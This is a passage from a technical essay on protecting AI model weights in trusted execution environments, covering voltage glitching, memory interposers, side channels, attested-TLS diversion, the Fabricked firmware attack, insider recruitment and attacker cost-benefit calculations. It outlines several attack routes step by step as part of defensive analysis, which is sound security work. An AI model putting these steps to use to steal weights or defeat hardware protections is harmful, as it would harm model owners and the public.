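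Publishing a new type of attack does not immediately lower its score, because evaluators keep counting the time and expertise that went into developing it until certification bodies agree that it is mature. After that, they award no points for its development. If evaluators dropped all 10 points for time and expertise in identification, the AMD glitch would fall from 18 to 8 and DDRop from 22 to 12. Attackers can download the code long before certification bodies agree, so for a published attack the exploitation subtotal is a better guide to the present danger than the total.

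Automated search mainly reduces elapsed time. Hossain and colleagues measured a roughly thousandfold speed-up for AES in the GlitchLab tests, but this would not change a score because both search times were under an hour. Faster search matters more when it moves an attack into a lower time band. If an attacker could prepare and glitch a new Epyc processor in under an hour, the exploitation score would fall by 3 points, taking the total from 18 to 15, below the Basic threshold. That would be difficult on Zen 3, where the average wait with good settings was already 46.5 minutes.

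A commercial search tool could also reduce the expertise required. Someone who can run it from a manual counts as proficient, which scores 3 points less than expert in the identification phase. But the tool needs a working way to disturb the supply voltage, and finding one on an unfamiliar server board would probably still take an expert.

GlitchLab's search methods use machine learning, so its results measure one narrow kind of AI assistance. No comparable measurement exists for AI agents that plan and carry out a whole attack. O'Donoghue lists agentic AI as a new topic in rating how long software attacks take, but gives no figures, so there is no basis yet for subtracting points.

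Scores can also rise when manufacturers improve their chips. According to PSA Certified, the spark from a gas lighter could once disturb chips that had no protection. Designers now routinely add circuits that monitor voltage and clock frequency, and an attack on a well-designed chip may require several successful glitches at different moments.

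## Defences and the costs they add for an attacker

A defence can make an attack slower, require more skill or better equipment, require closer access to the machine, or prevent the result of one attack from working elsewhere. Preventing reuse is especially valuable because an attacker can then no longer buy a chip, attack it in private, and use the result against another machine. The other effects matter only if they apply to the attacker's easiest route.

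### Voltage and timing monitors

He and colleagues built a monitor that raises an alarm when a glitch slows a chip's logic. Its main part is a delay line, a chain of ordinary gates. A pulse normally gets through the chain slightly before the clock signal falls. A voltage drop slows these gates along with the rest of the chip, and if the pulse arrives after the clock signal has fallen, the monitor raises the alarm in the same clock cycle.

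Suppose the clock stays high for 0.5 nanoseconds and the pulse normally takes 0.45. A glitch that slows the gates by 30% stretches the pulse to 0.585 nanoseconds and triggers the alarm. A glitch that slows them by 10% stretches it to 0.495 nanoseconds and does not trigger the alarm, but it can still cause an error on any path with less than 10% to spare. The designer can tighten the threshold, but ordinary noise on the supply may then cause false alarms.

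Each monitor takes up 1,500 square micrometres in an old 65-nanometre process and draws at most about 1.1 milliwatts. A large chip needs many monitors because an electromagnetic pulse may disturb only a small region. A thousand of them would occupy 1.5% of a chip one centimetre square and use about one watt.

He and colleagues, who designed the monitor, report that it detected faults caused by voltage, electromagnetic signals and temperature. A pair of monitors detected all twelve types of clock glitch that the team defined. The designers ran these tests themselves, at clock speeds of up to 1.26 GHz, but the cores of server processors and GPUs run faster. A laser can bypass the monitor by flipping a bit directly. Adding light sensors to detect lasers increased the circuit area by between 3% and 28% in the designs that He and colleagues cite.

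The monitor's cost to an attacker depends on what the chip does after an alarm. If the chip only restarts, the attacker can keep trying until a glitch goes undetected. Erasing the keys after a few alarms would limit the number of attempts, but a faulty power supply could then trigger the erasure and disable a customer's server.

*One Glitch to Rule Them All* calls an NVIDIA patent promising, in which circuits on independent supplies check one another's voltage, but warns that some glitch shapes may still escape any particular detector. The paper also rejects authenticating the commands sent to the voltage regulator, because an attacker can alter the regulator's output signal or replace the regulator.

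### Repeated checks in boot code

Boot code can check a signature twice, so that one skipped instruction is not enough to start the attacker's program. It can also represent "accept" and "reject" by values that differ in many bits, such as 01011010 and 10100101, so that a single flipped bit does not turn one into the other, as it would with 0 and 1. A counter that advances at each step of the program can reveal a skipped step.

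Repeated checks mainly make an attack take longer. In the Berlin team's experiments on the Zen 3 processor, 0.129% of glitches succeeded, so the waiting-time formula gives a mean wait of 41 minutes. If the boot program had required two independent glitches in the same run, each with that success rate, the mean wait would have been about 22 days.

This estimate assumes that the attacker has already found both settings. Saß, Mitev and Sadeghi made that search much shorter on small microcontrollers. The second check also adds less protection if a single disturbance can defeat both checks.

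The extra checks slow the program, but this matters little for boot code that runs once. The manufacturer's bigger problem is that the first boot program sits in read-only memory, so the checks have to be right before production. According to *One Glitch to Rule Them All*, no existing model covers every possible fault, so designers cannot prove that a set of checks is complete.

### Keys derived from the running code

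The Berlin team also proposed a way to make a stolen endorsement key useless. It follows the Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), a model from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry standards body. The boot program hashes the next program before starting it and derives the key from that hash:

k = KDF(s, H(code))

Here s is a secret fixed in the chip, H is a hash function, and KDF is a key derivation function that is impractical to reverse. The boot program must make s unreadable before it starts the next program. The table shows the result with invented, shortened values.

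| Program the chip starts | Hash | Derived key | Does the manufacturer certify the key? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer's firmware | 4A | 91 | Yes |
| The attacker's program | C7 | 2E | No |

If a glitch makes the boot program accept the attacker's program, the chip derives key 2E, which the attacker can read and use to sign reports. A key server rejects those reports because no certificate exists for 2E. The attacker cannot calculate 91 from 2E, and with a real hash function, it is practically impossible to change the program so that its hash is 4A. Under AMD's existing scheme, the same attacker only had to label the program as version 255 to obtain genuine keys.

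Altered firmware could still decrypt memory on the attacked server. But it could not sign an acceptable report, so a key server that checks the report would never send the data key to that machine.

The attacker can get around this protection by stealing key 91 while the manufacturer's firmware is running, for instance through a software flaw or an electromagnetic side channel. A second glitch might also disturb the hashing. The manufacturer has to certify a new key after every firmware change, even one unrelated to security, and servers can no longer report an older version for compatibility. The Berlin team said it could not fully judge whether the scheme was practical without knowing AMD's requirements.

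### Masking and shuffling

Masking splits a secret into random parts so that no single value in the chip depends on the secret alone. Suppose the secret is a weight of 2 and the input is 3. The chip can split the weight into 9 and −7, multiply each part by 3 to get 27 and −21, and add the results to get 6. It chooses a new split for every run, so an attacker who measures only one of the multiplications sees random data.

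An attacker can respond by combining measurements of both parts. In noisy recordings, if each part alone would give a correlation of ρ, the combined signal gives roughly ρ² at best. The 28/ρ² rule then becomes:

n ≈ 28 / ρ⁴

At a correlation of 0.01, masking raises the number of traces an attacker needs from 280,000 to 2.8 billion. At the 400 traces a second achieved on the iPhone 4, recording them would take 81 days instead of 12 minutes. The added burden is mostly time and storage. Masking helps less on a chip with a clear signal. At a correlation of 0.25, it raises the count only from about 450 to 7,200.

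In neural networks, masking is difficult in the steps between layers. Many networks replace negative results with zero, and the chip cannot do this to each part separately. In the example, 27 would stay and −21 would become 0, giving 27 instead of 6. Such steps need extra calculations that keep the parts separate. Masking the weights also doubles the number of multiplications and the memory the weights occupy, so a model with a trillion 8-bit weights would need two terabytes instead of one.

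Shuffling means performing the same operations in a random order. If a weight's signal can appear at any of 16 moments, an attacker who looks at only one moment finds it there one time in 16. This reduces the correlation by a factor of 16 and increases the number of traces needed by a factor of 256. If the attacker adds up the signal from all 16 moments, the number of traces needed increases by a factor of only about 16.

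GPUs already have a little of this randomness, because their schedulers do not always run a group of threads in the same clock cycle. Horvath and colleagues compensated by averaging over three to five cycles. Deliberate shuffling would have to spread the work much further, which could disrupt the regular memory access that makes GPUs fast.

Horvath and colleagues say that masking and shuffling could significantly hinder weight extraction, but they report no measured overhead for either and did not test a protected network. The doubling above is therefore a lower bound on the extra arithmetic, and the effect on a language model's speed could be larger.

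### Why shielding works only at a distance

A metal enclosure weakens the fields that reach an antenna outside. If it reduces the signal to a tenth and the receiver causes most of the noise, the attacker needs 100 times as many traces. The *Kraken* test at one metre used 2 million traces and did not reliably identify single weights. With such an enclosure, the attacker would need 200 million traces to get the same result.

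Horvath and colleagues conclude that metal shielding would solve the far-field problem without masking or shuffling. Shielding requires no change to the model or the chip, but the enclosure needs openings for air and cables, which can let some of the signal out.

Metal shielding has little effect against a probe on the chip, because the attacker can open the enclosure and measure from inside. The team that attacked the iPhone 4 removed a metal shield. Shielding still makes an attack harder, because the attacker has to work on the open server instead of eavesdropping from the next room.

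### Memory integrity and freshness

A processor can detect old data by counting writes. Each time it writes a block, it increases the block's counter and includes the new value in the authentication code. Suppose the counter is 7 and an interposer supplies the copy from write 6. That copy's code was computed with 6, so the processor rejects it. The check also detects DDRop's dropped writes, because the counter increases while the old block remains in memory.

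If memory encryption depends on a counter that changes with each write, identical data no longer produces the same ciphertext, and the ciphertext dictionaries used in WireTap and TEE.fail stop working. An attacker would still see which addresses a program uses. Glitches and electromagnetic measurements would work as before.

The counters also need protection from replay, and there are too many to keep on the chip. One solution is a tree in which each group of counters has its own counter, ending in a single value that never leaves the processor. With 64-byte blocks and groups of eight, 512 megabytes of memory needs 8 levels and a terabyte needs 12. A read from memory can trigger another read at every level, although caching the upper levels avoids most of these. With 8-byte counters, the lowest level alone takes up an eighth as much space as the data.

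These costs help explain why Intel's and AMD's server TEEs lack the protection. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) notes that Intel discontinued the client version of SGX partly for performance reasons, and considers it unrealistic to wait for a hardware fix.

### Checking the memory at startup

Firmware can test at startup whether two addresses lead to the same memory cell, as they did in BadRAM, the $10 attack on AMD. The test adds little overhead because it runs once, and AMD introduced such a check in response.

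Battering RAM defeated the startup check for duplicate addresses because its interposer redirects addresses only after startup. The check still made the attack harder, since the attackers had to design an active circuit board. Repeating the check while the server runs would catch a careless attacker, but one who controls the host's software may be able to switch the interposer off before each check. DDRop does not redirect addresses, so the check would miss it.

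### Guarded custody

Locked racks, cameras and supervised maintenance hinder any attack that needs physical access. They help most against methods that need long access, such as two weeks of recording with a probe. DDRop takes minutes to install, so guards would have to prevent even one short unsupervised visit. A later inspection may find nothing, since KU Leuven says that Battering RAM leaves no trace.

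Custody requires staff and time from the operator on every repair. It also requires the model's owner to trust the operator to guard its machines against its own employees, which a TEE is supposed to make unnecessary. Guards do not prevent tampering before delivery, nor do they stop an attacker who buys a server, unless the key server can distinguish that machine from the guarded ones.

### Tamper-responding enclosures

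A tamper-responding enclosure erases keys or disables the device when someone opens it. An attack then requires more skill and equipment, because the attacker has to get past the sensors without triggering them. The attacker may also destroy several machines while practising.

AMD is moving some tamper protection into the chip package. TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* describes Versal TR, a family of adaptive processors for uses such as defence and financial technology. AMD bonds a second piece of silicon, covered with sensors, to the back of the main one. If someone tampers with this layer or removes it, the chip will not start. The back needs protection because silicon is transparent to near-infrared light, which lets an attacker observe the transistors through it or aim a laser at them.

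AMD plans to ship samples of Versal TR in the second half of 2027 and says that tamper-resistant does not mean tamper-proof. No independent test exists yet. Versal TR is not a server processor, and a sensor layer on the chip would not protect the separate memory sockets where attackers insert interposers.

An enclosure around the whole server could cover those sockets, but it would have to let out the heat of several GPUs, and opening it to replace a failed memory module could erase the keys. According to TechRadar, AMD says that customers who build such protection themselves pay for extra components, specialist engineering and testing. AMD still suggested enclosures and protective coatings to high-risk users of an older chip family after a researcher read partly decrypted configuration data through the back of a chip.

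### Key rotation and revocation

Changing keys regularly limits how long a stolen one is useful. For model weights, this works only if the attacker has not yet copied the encrypted file, because the old key still decrypts any copy made under it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that attackers may store encrypted weights until they find a way to decrypt them. Operators therefore also have to delete the old files and tightly control who can download the new ones.

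Pattern Labs and Anthropic also advise against protecting too many copies of a model with one key. If each copy has its own key, an attacker needs the file that matches the stolen key. This is a small obstacle for an attacker who controls the storage, since every copy contains the same weights. Separate keys also require the owner to encrypt and store a very large file many times.

Operators also need to maintain the list of programs allowed to receive a key. If an old model loader on the list turns out to have a flaw, an attacker can start that version on a genuine machine, let it receive the key through the normal process, and use the flaw to extract the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave". Operators can defend against it by removing retired programs from the key server's policy, which takes little work but is easy to forget.

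Revoking a chip's certificate helps only if somebody discovers that the chip's key was stolen, which is unlikely when the attacker worked on a purchased chip. Sakurai adds that revocation through the manufacturer can take time, and proposes that the organisation running the machines keep its own revocation list.

### How an attested connection can go to the wrong machine

An attestation report shows what a chip is running, but not necessarily who holds it. Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that protects most web connections, normally identifies the server with a certificate. Attested TLS combines TLS with remote attestation. In *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026) examined two versions, one from Intel and one from a draft internet standard. Both replace the certificate with attestation evidence, so the client learns about the server's software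 but not whose server it is.

This allows a diversion attack, for example when a model owner sends a data key to a cloud provider.

1. The attacker buys a server and extracts its attestation key, for instance with an interposer.
2. The owner opens a connection to the provider, and the attacker redirects it to their own machine.
3. The attacker's machine presents a forged report, and the owner accepts it and sends the data key.

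*RATS Security Considerations* (2026), an IETF internet-draft by researchers who reported the problem, says that an attacker can use a key stolen from any machine in the world for diversion if the attestation evidence contains no unique hardware identifier. Guards at the provider's data centre don't prevent this, because the attacker never goes there.

The research led to a vulnerability identifier, CVE-2026-33697, rated high severity. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* lists Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp and Edgeless Systems' Contrast among the affected products. Its account mixes diversion with a relay attack, in which the client checks a report from the right server but encrypts its data for a malicious one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented relay attacks.

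Formal analysis shows that a protocol permits an attack, but not how often attackers could carry it out against a deployed service. In *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, Van Lare (2026) argues that the flaw is in one method of tying attestation to a connection, not in the hardware's root of trust. Van Lare works for Anjuna, a confidential computing vendor that claims its own design already avoids the flaw.

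### Tying attestation to a known owner

Sakurai's TEE Anchor stops the diversion described above by checking that the organisation running the machine has certified its processor. The organisation reads the processor's unique identifier and signs a certificate for it. During attestation, the verifier compares this identifier with the one in the report or in the manufacturer's certificate. A stolen attestation key does not help the attacker, because the manufacturer's certificate ties the key to the attacker's own processor, which is not in one of the organisation's machines.

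The check added about 5.2 milliseconds to verification on Intel TDX and 5.5 on SGX. Registering a machine took 5.7 to 7.1 milliseconds. These are Sakurai's own measurements, and they don't include the greater effort of keeping the list accurate when machines move, fail or change owners.

Manufacturers offer similar schemes. AMD's Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) ties reports to a particular cloud provider, and Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements let an owner sign for its machines. Each covers only its manufacturer's TEEs. Another proposal, Data Center Execution Assurance, adds a Trusted Platform Module to identify the host. Sakurai cites about 300 milliseconds for a report from a virtual module and 550 for one from a separate chip.

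Such checks raise the cost of access because the attacker has to reach the guarded machine. Their reliability depends on the organisation that signs the certificate, which could sign for a server in an unlocked room. Sakurai's threat model excludes attackers who can physically reach the organisation's own machines, so an employee with that access and a DDRop board would still succeed.

A matching identifier also cannot rule out every relay, since the report may come from the right machine while the connection ends elsewhere. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) presents TLSLatch, which attests where the server's key for the current connection originated and holds back the client's sensitive data until that check succeeds. Its developers tested it on Hygon CSV, a Chinese TEE, but not on Intel or AMD hardware.

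### What shipping processors have

Server processors include several partial defences. One is a Zen 5 feature that AMD calls ciphertext hiding, which TEE.fail got around. The table lists manufacturers' claims separately from outsiders' findings.

| Defence | Manufacturer's position | Independent result |
|---|---|---|
| Glitch countermeasures in newer AMD Epyc processors | Integrity checks "may deter" faults | No published test on Zen 4 or Zen 5 |
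| Glitch countermeasures in NVIDIA GPUs | Reported for newer Tegra chips, not for data-centre GPUs | No published test |
| AMD's versioned endorsement key | An update makes older stolen keys useless | Defeated on Zen 3 by a glitch |
| AMD's ciphertext hiding | Stops the hypervisor from reading encrypted memory | Defeated by an interposer on the memory bus |
| AMD's memory check at startup | Stops BadRAM | Defeated by Battering RAM |
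| Intel's optional cryptographic integrity mode | Partial integrity protection against physical attacks, none against replay | Stopped DDRop's debug attack, but not its forged reports |
| AMD's and Intel's owner endorsements | Tie a report to a cloud provider or owner | Sakurai compared the designs but did not attack them |

Ciphertext hiding still works against the attacker AMD designed it to stop, so buyers need to check which attacker a feature addresses. No manufacturer has made a public claim about masking or shuffling on data-centre GPUs, and no one has independently tested either defence there.

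## Weighing the cost of an attack against the value of the model

An attack potential rating measures effort but not reward. An attacker who wants a profit also has to consider what the stolen model is worth. On average, an attack pays if:

p·V > F + n·c + D

Here p is the chance that the attack yields a usable model, and V is the model's value to the attacker when they obtain it. F is the one-off cost of developing the attack, n is the number of machines to attack, c is the cost per machine, and D is the expected cost of being caught.

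Suppose an attack has a 50% chance of delivering a model worth $10 million, so its expected value, p·V, is $5 million. Development costs $1 million, and the attacker has to attack two machines at $100,000 each. There is a 10% chance of being caught and losing $3 million, so the expected loss, D, is $300,000. The total expected cost is $1.5 million, and the attacker gains $3.5 million on average. All dollar amounts and probabilities in this section are invented unless a source is named.

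An attacker who has developed or downloaded an attack should leave F out of the decision to attack again, because that money is already spent. For this reason, RAND (2024) warns against judging a system's security by the full cost of an attack. State attackers build up methods and use them many times, so each further attack costs them far less than the first.

The attack also has to be better than other ways of getting the same model. Suppose a bribe costs $1 million and works 20% of the time, while a physical attack costs $4 million and works 60% of the time. For a model worth $6 million, the bribe gains $200,000 on average and the physical attack loses $400,000. For a model worth $20 million, the bribe gains $3 million and the physical attack gains $8 million. A more valuable model can therefore attract attackers to a more expensive but more reliable method.

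### What a stolen model is worth

Stolen models have no open market, so V has to be estimated. One starting point is the thief's cost of training an equally good model. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A company that could train such a model itself would not pay more than that for a stolen copy unless it was in a hurry. An attacker without the chips or the expertise might pay more.

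The cost of matching a given model falls quickly. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report, say that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months. That figure comes from language models evaluated between 2012 and 2023. If computing prices stay the same, the replacement cost after t months is:

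R(t) = R(0) × 2^(−t/8)

After one year, matching a model costs about 35% of the original amount. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so if the trend has continued, matching it in October 2026 would cost about $1.9 million instead of $78 million. This assumes the thief knows the better algorithms. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat that knowledge as a separate target for theft, and note that stolen weights can reveal some of it.

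Another approach is to estimate what the thief could earn. The owner's revenue is a poor guide, because a thief cannot openly sell access to a famous model and still has to pay for GPUs to run it. The income also stops once anyone can download an equally good open-weight model, meaning one whose developer has published the weights. If the thief earns m a month after expenses, the open-weight equivalent appears after T months and the attack takes d months, then:

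V = m × (T − d)

If m is $3 million and T is nine months, a two-month attack yields a model worth $21 million, while a six-month attack yields one worth $9 million. A defence that slows the attacker therefore reduces V and also raises the costs.

The owner's loss can be much larger than the thief's gain. Someone who posts weights on the internet may earn nothing, but the owner cannot get them back. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The owner should therefore use V to predict whether a thief would attack, and its own expected loss to decide how much to spend on defence.

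### When money is a poor measure

A government does not need to profit from an attack. RAND reports that the US Department of Defense budgeted at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020, and cites an estimate of $400 million to $800 million for North Korea's spending. A few million dollars for a new hardware attack would not deter either government.

Skilled teams are scarcer than money, and RAND describes the most capable states as running only a handful of top-priority operations. For such an attacker, stealing a model means giving up another operation that the team could have carried out. A developer would have to estimate how its model ranks among a foreign government's targets, which is harder than estimating a price. The risk of being caught is also hard to express in dollars, since a state can protect its officers from prosecution but may face retaliation.

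The break-even test also ignores harm to other people. A terrorist group might use a stolen model without earning anything from it. Once an attacker has the weights, the developer can no longer monitor or refuse requests, and RAND estimated in 2024 that running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. If a theft has a 1% chance of happening and would cause $10 billion of damage to the public, the expected harm is $100 million, even if the thief values the model at only $1 million. A developer that considered only the thief's profit would spend far too little on security.

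### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts and, instead of putting a price on the model, sorted cyber operations into five "operational capacities", from amateurs to the most capable states. They then defined five security levels, each describing what a developer would need to withstand the corresponding capacity.

| Security level | Attackers it should withstand | Examples of physical protection | Independent layers of defence |
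|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | An ordinary cloud data centre | – |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate efforts | Guards, restricted and logged visits | – |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Two locked doors or checkpoints, regular searches for intruders and devices | 2 |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | No entry for one or two people without further approval, no personal devices nearby | 4 |
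| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Supervision of everyone who enters, rigorous device inspections | 8 |

Only the top two of RAND's security levels, SL4 and SL5, include protection against electromagnetic side channels. At SL4, the room should protect against eavesdropping and the simplest attacks on emissions, for example by keeping the devices that hold the weights away from thin walls shared with an untrusted space. SL5 adds noise, time delays and other advanced measures. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable.

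Confidential computing also becomes a requirement at SL4. The TEE must resist physical attacks, the key that encrypts the weights must never leave it, and it may run only audited, signed code that outputs nothing but the model's answers. RAND noted that the confidential GPUs of 2024 did not protect against physical attacks. The later memory-bus attacks showed that Intel's and AMD's server CPUs do not meet this requirement either.

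More guards can make physical access much harder, but a TEE with this weakness still does not meet the SL4 condition. RAND advises against relying on one type of defence to compensate for weakness in another, because an attacker needs only one open route.

RAND's 2024 view of who could carry out a hardware attack now looks somewhat dated. RAND thought that probably only large organisations with regular experience of physical attacks would develop the skills to defeat hardware protection. A criminal group using the DDRop team's published designs and code would still need skilled people, but would no longer have to invent the method.

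The levels are also expert judgements, not measurements. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the highest levels. Some thought SL3 was enough against every attacker, while others thought no system would seriously hinder the most capable states. Side-channel attacks were among the subjects they disagreed about most.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extend the scheme from weights to algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge behind a model. A company might choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights if it considers the weights the more likely target. The researchers leave that choice, and the comparison of costs and benefits, to each organisation. A developer can therefore use the levels to estimate roughly what it takes to stop a given attacker, but not to decide whether the expense is worthwhile.

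### Insiders

An employee with access to the weights may be able to steal a model without defeating any hardware. An attacker can recruit such a person with a bribe or, as RAND points out, by pretending to work for someone else or presenting the request as a harmless favour or a paid product test. Participants in the study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rated recruitment and similar methods as highly feasible for attackers at all five capacities. Their ratings concern algorithmic insights, which a person can memorise, whereas weights are harder to remove because the files are so large.

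Limiting access reduces the number of people an attacker can try to recruit. At SL3, RAND suggests allowing at most 20 people to copy the weights and 100 to run their own programs on them through an interface with limited output. If each person independently had a 2% chance of accepting an offer, an attacker who approached all 20 would have a 33% chance of finding at least one willing person, compared with 87% for an attacker who approached 100. Every refusal would also give the company a chance to discover the attempt.

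Limits on output make it slow to copy weights. In one of RAND's examples, a server releases no more than 400 kilobytes an hour, so a terabyte of weights would take about 285 years to copy, but a 32-byte data key would take only a third of a second. The limit therefore protects the weights only if the attacker cannot get the encrypted file elsewhere.

An attacker can also recruit an employee to help with a physical attack. A technician who repairs servers may have no access to the weights, but could install a DDRop board in minutes. The bribe is then one of the costs in c, and the TEE's weakness gives the attacker many more employees to choose from.

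### Distillation

Distillation avoids the developer's systems almost entirely. The attacker sends many questions to the model through its public interface (API) and trains another model on the answers. This second model imitates the original's behaviour but does not contain its weights.

Collecting 10 billion tokens of the model's answers at $10 per million would cost the attacker $100,000, before the cost of training an imitation on them. If the imitation is worth $4 million and the original $10 million, a physical attack makes sense only if the additional $6 million justifies its extra cost and risk. An attacker who needs only one of the model's skills, such as writing a certain kind of code, may lose little by choosing the imitation.

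The developer can limit the number of requests and block customers whose questions look like an attempt to copy the model. RAND recommends both, but the experts it interviewed were very uncertain about these attacks and the defences against them. If a developer uses a model only internally, outsiders cannot send it questions, so physical attacks and insiders become more important.

### Fabricked and other software attacks

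A software attack that breaks the TEE gives an attacker much of what a physical attack does, without any special equipment. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) describes such an attack on AMD SEV-SNP. The attack exploits the Infinity Fabric, the network inside an AMD processor that carries data between its cores, memory and devices.

The motherboard's firmware configures part of this network each time the server starts. AMD treats that firmware as untrusted, since the cloud provider controls it. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* explains how the attack works:

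1. The firmware is supposed to make two calls to the AMD Secure Processor that lock the network's settings. The attacker's firmware skips them, so the settings remain open to change.
2. The attacker sets up a routing rule, of a kind meant for devices, that covers the memory reserved for SEV-SNP's table of page owners. Because of a second flaw, the Secure Processor's own writes follow this rule and never reach the table.
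3. The Secure Processor reports that SEV-SNP has started correctly, although the table was never set up. The hypervisor can now read and write the memory of any confidential virtual machine.

Like DDRop, this attack defeats the protection by discarding writes, but the attacker doesn't have to touch the hardware. Schlüter and colleagues also forged attestation reports. According to Tom's Hardware, the attack works every time and requires no code inside the victim's virtual machine. The researchers confirmed it on Zen 5 and told AMD in August 2025. AMD released firmware updates for Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5, and the details became public in April 2026.

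Fabricked is one of several such attacks. In *BREAKFAST*, Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde (2026) also manipulate the Infinity Fabric, but to make the Secure Processor write values that the attacker chooses. In *StackWarp*, Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues (2026) attack SEV-SNP through the part of the processor core that manages the stack, a program's list of return addresses and temporary data. They conclude that SEV-SNP cannot guarantee integrity while simultaneous multithreading, which runs two programs on one core, is switched on.

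For an operator who already controls the server's software, these attacks bring c close to zero. They are also harder for an outsider to notice than a visit to the server room. A physical attack is therefore worthwhile only against servers that have the fixes, or for an attacker who cannot control the host. Manufacturers can often correct a software flaw with an update, but they cannot update the memory encryption in existing processors to stop an interposer. An owner planning several years ahead can expect software flaws to be found and fixed over time, but physical attacks to remain possible until the hardware is replaced.

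A key server can refuse machines with old firmware, but on Epyc Milan (Zen 3) an attacker can forge the version number. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* describes how two researchers ran their own code on the Secure Processor and extracted the secret behind its endorsement keys. AMD had blocked reads of the fuses that hold such secrets but had not properly blocked writes. With the secret, the researchers could forge a report for any firmware version, including one with all the latest fixes.

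The attacker needs full control of a Milan server, including the firmware stored on its motherboard, but not physical access. The researchers published the complete exploit code, so for a later attacker F is mainly the time it takes to get that code working.

### How one extracted key changes the number of machines

An attacker who extracts the endorsement key from a purchased chip can avoid many visits to guarded servers. Suppose the attacker wants 20 models from different companies, whose key servers all accept any genuine chip of the same type. Developing the attack costs $100,000 whether the attacker targets a purchased chip or the guarded servers.

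| | Attack each company's server | Extract one key and reuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Machines attacked (n) | 20 guarded servers | 1 purchased server |
| Cost per machine (c) | $150,000 | $20,000 |
| Further work per model | – | $5,000 |
| Total, including development | $3.1 million | $220,000 |
| Cost per model | $155,000 | $11,000 |

The difference in risk is just as important. If each visit to a guarded server carries a 5% chance of being caught, an attacker who makes 20 visits has a 64% chance of being caught at least once. Extracting the key requires no visits, but the attacker could still be traced through the forged reports or the theft of the encrypted files.

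Revocation reduces this advantage only if it comes quickly. If the manufacturer revoked the key after every fifth theft, the attacker would need four servers instead of one, which would add $60,000, or $3,000 per model. A key server that accepts only known machines is more effective, because the attacker would have to go back to attacking the guarded servers.

Logs can help the owner notice a theft. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend recording every use of the key server. For especially dangerous models, they suggest keeping the server offline except when a machine needs to load the weights. An attacker with a forged report would then have to use it at one of those times, when an unexpected second request would be easier to spot.

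### Three worked cases

The cases below apply the test to different places where a model might run. The amounts are assumptions chosen to show which terms matter, not estimates for any real company.

| | Fine-tuned model on an edge device | Company model in a rented cloud | Frontier model in a guarded data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to the attacker (V) | $300,000 | $2 million | $1 billion |
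| Chance of success (p) | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| One-off cost (F) | $60,000 | $100,000 | $20 million |
| Machines and cost of each (n × c) | 3 × $2,000 | 1 × $20,000 | 1 × $5 million |
| Expected cost of being caught (D) | $5,000 | $50,000 | $50 million |
| **Expected value (p·V)** | **$150,000** | **$600,000** | **$100 million** |
| **Total cost** | **$71,000** | **$170,000** | **$75 million** |
| Lowest chance of success that pays | 24% | 8.5% | 7.5% |

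A company adapts a public model to find defects in factory products and sells it inside an edge camera. A competitor buys three cameras, expecting to destroy two, and glitches the third to obtain the key that decrypts the model. The competitor does this in its own laboratory, so it runs little risk of being caught.

The glitch yields an average profit of $79,000, but distillation yields more. Suppose the competitor can spend $20,000 to show one camera many pictures and train an imitation on its outputs. If this works 80% of the time and the imitation is worth $180,000, the average profit is $124,000.

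If a published attack on the same chip cut F from $60,000 to $10,000, the glitch would yield $129,000 and become the better choice. The camera maker can make glitching unprofitable by choosing a chip that costs more than $139,000 to attack for the first time, but only until someone publishes the method. A unique key in each camera would not help, because every camera contains the same model.

A company runs its own model in a confidential virtual machine on a rented cloud, and its key server accepts any genuine processor of the right type. A criminal group buys a server with one of these processors and repeats a published attack to extract the attestation key. The group has a 60% chance of extracting a working key and a 50% chance of stealing the encrypted file, so its chance of doing both is the 30% shown in the table. It makes $430,000 on average.

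If the company's key server accepts only the cloud provider's registered machines, the group has to recruit a technician and attack one of those machines. Suppose p falls to 5%, c rises to $100,000 and D rises to $200,000. The expected value is now $100,000 and the cost is $400,000, so the attack no longer pays. The company doesn't need better hardware for this, but it now depends on the provider to keep the list accurate and guard the machines.

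The group might instead take over the company's administrator account at the cloud provider. If the provider also runs the key server, the group would not have to attack the TEE. With the same 30% chance of success and a total cost of $100,000, this attack would yield $500,000, more than the hardware attack did even before the change. The registered list therefore adds little protection unless the company also protects that account or runs its own key server.

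A state might value the model more highly and accept greater costs. RAND doubts that a standard cloud service can provide the isolation it requires at SL4, and says the developer's hardware would need at least a separate room. A company that expects an intelligence agency to target it would need a special arrangement with its cloud provider.

**The guarded data centre.** A frontier developer sends the data key directly to its GPUs, so the published attacks on CPU memory do not help an attacker. The attacker has to develop a new attack on the GPU and find someone to carry it out inside the building. These assumptions give an average profit of $25 million, but a 5% chance of success instead of 10% would turn that into a loss, because the expected value would halve to $50 million, which is less than the cost.

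Delay has a similar effect. If the attack takes a year and the model's value falls as quickly as its replacement cost, V drops to about $354 million. The expected value is then about $35 million, and the attack loses $40 million on average. A state that puts the cost of being caught at $5 million instead of $50 million would still gain about $5 million on average.

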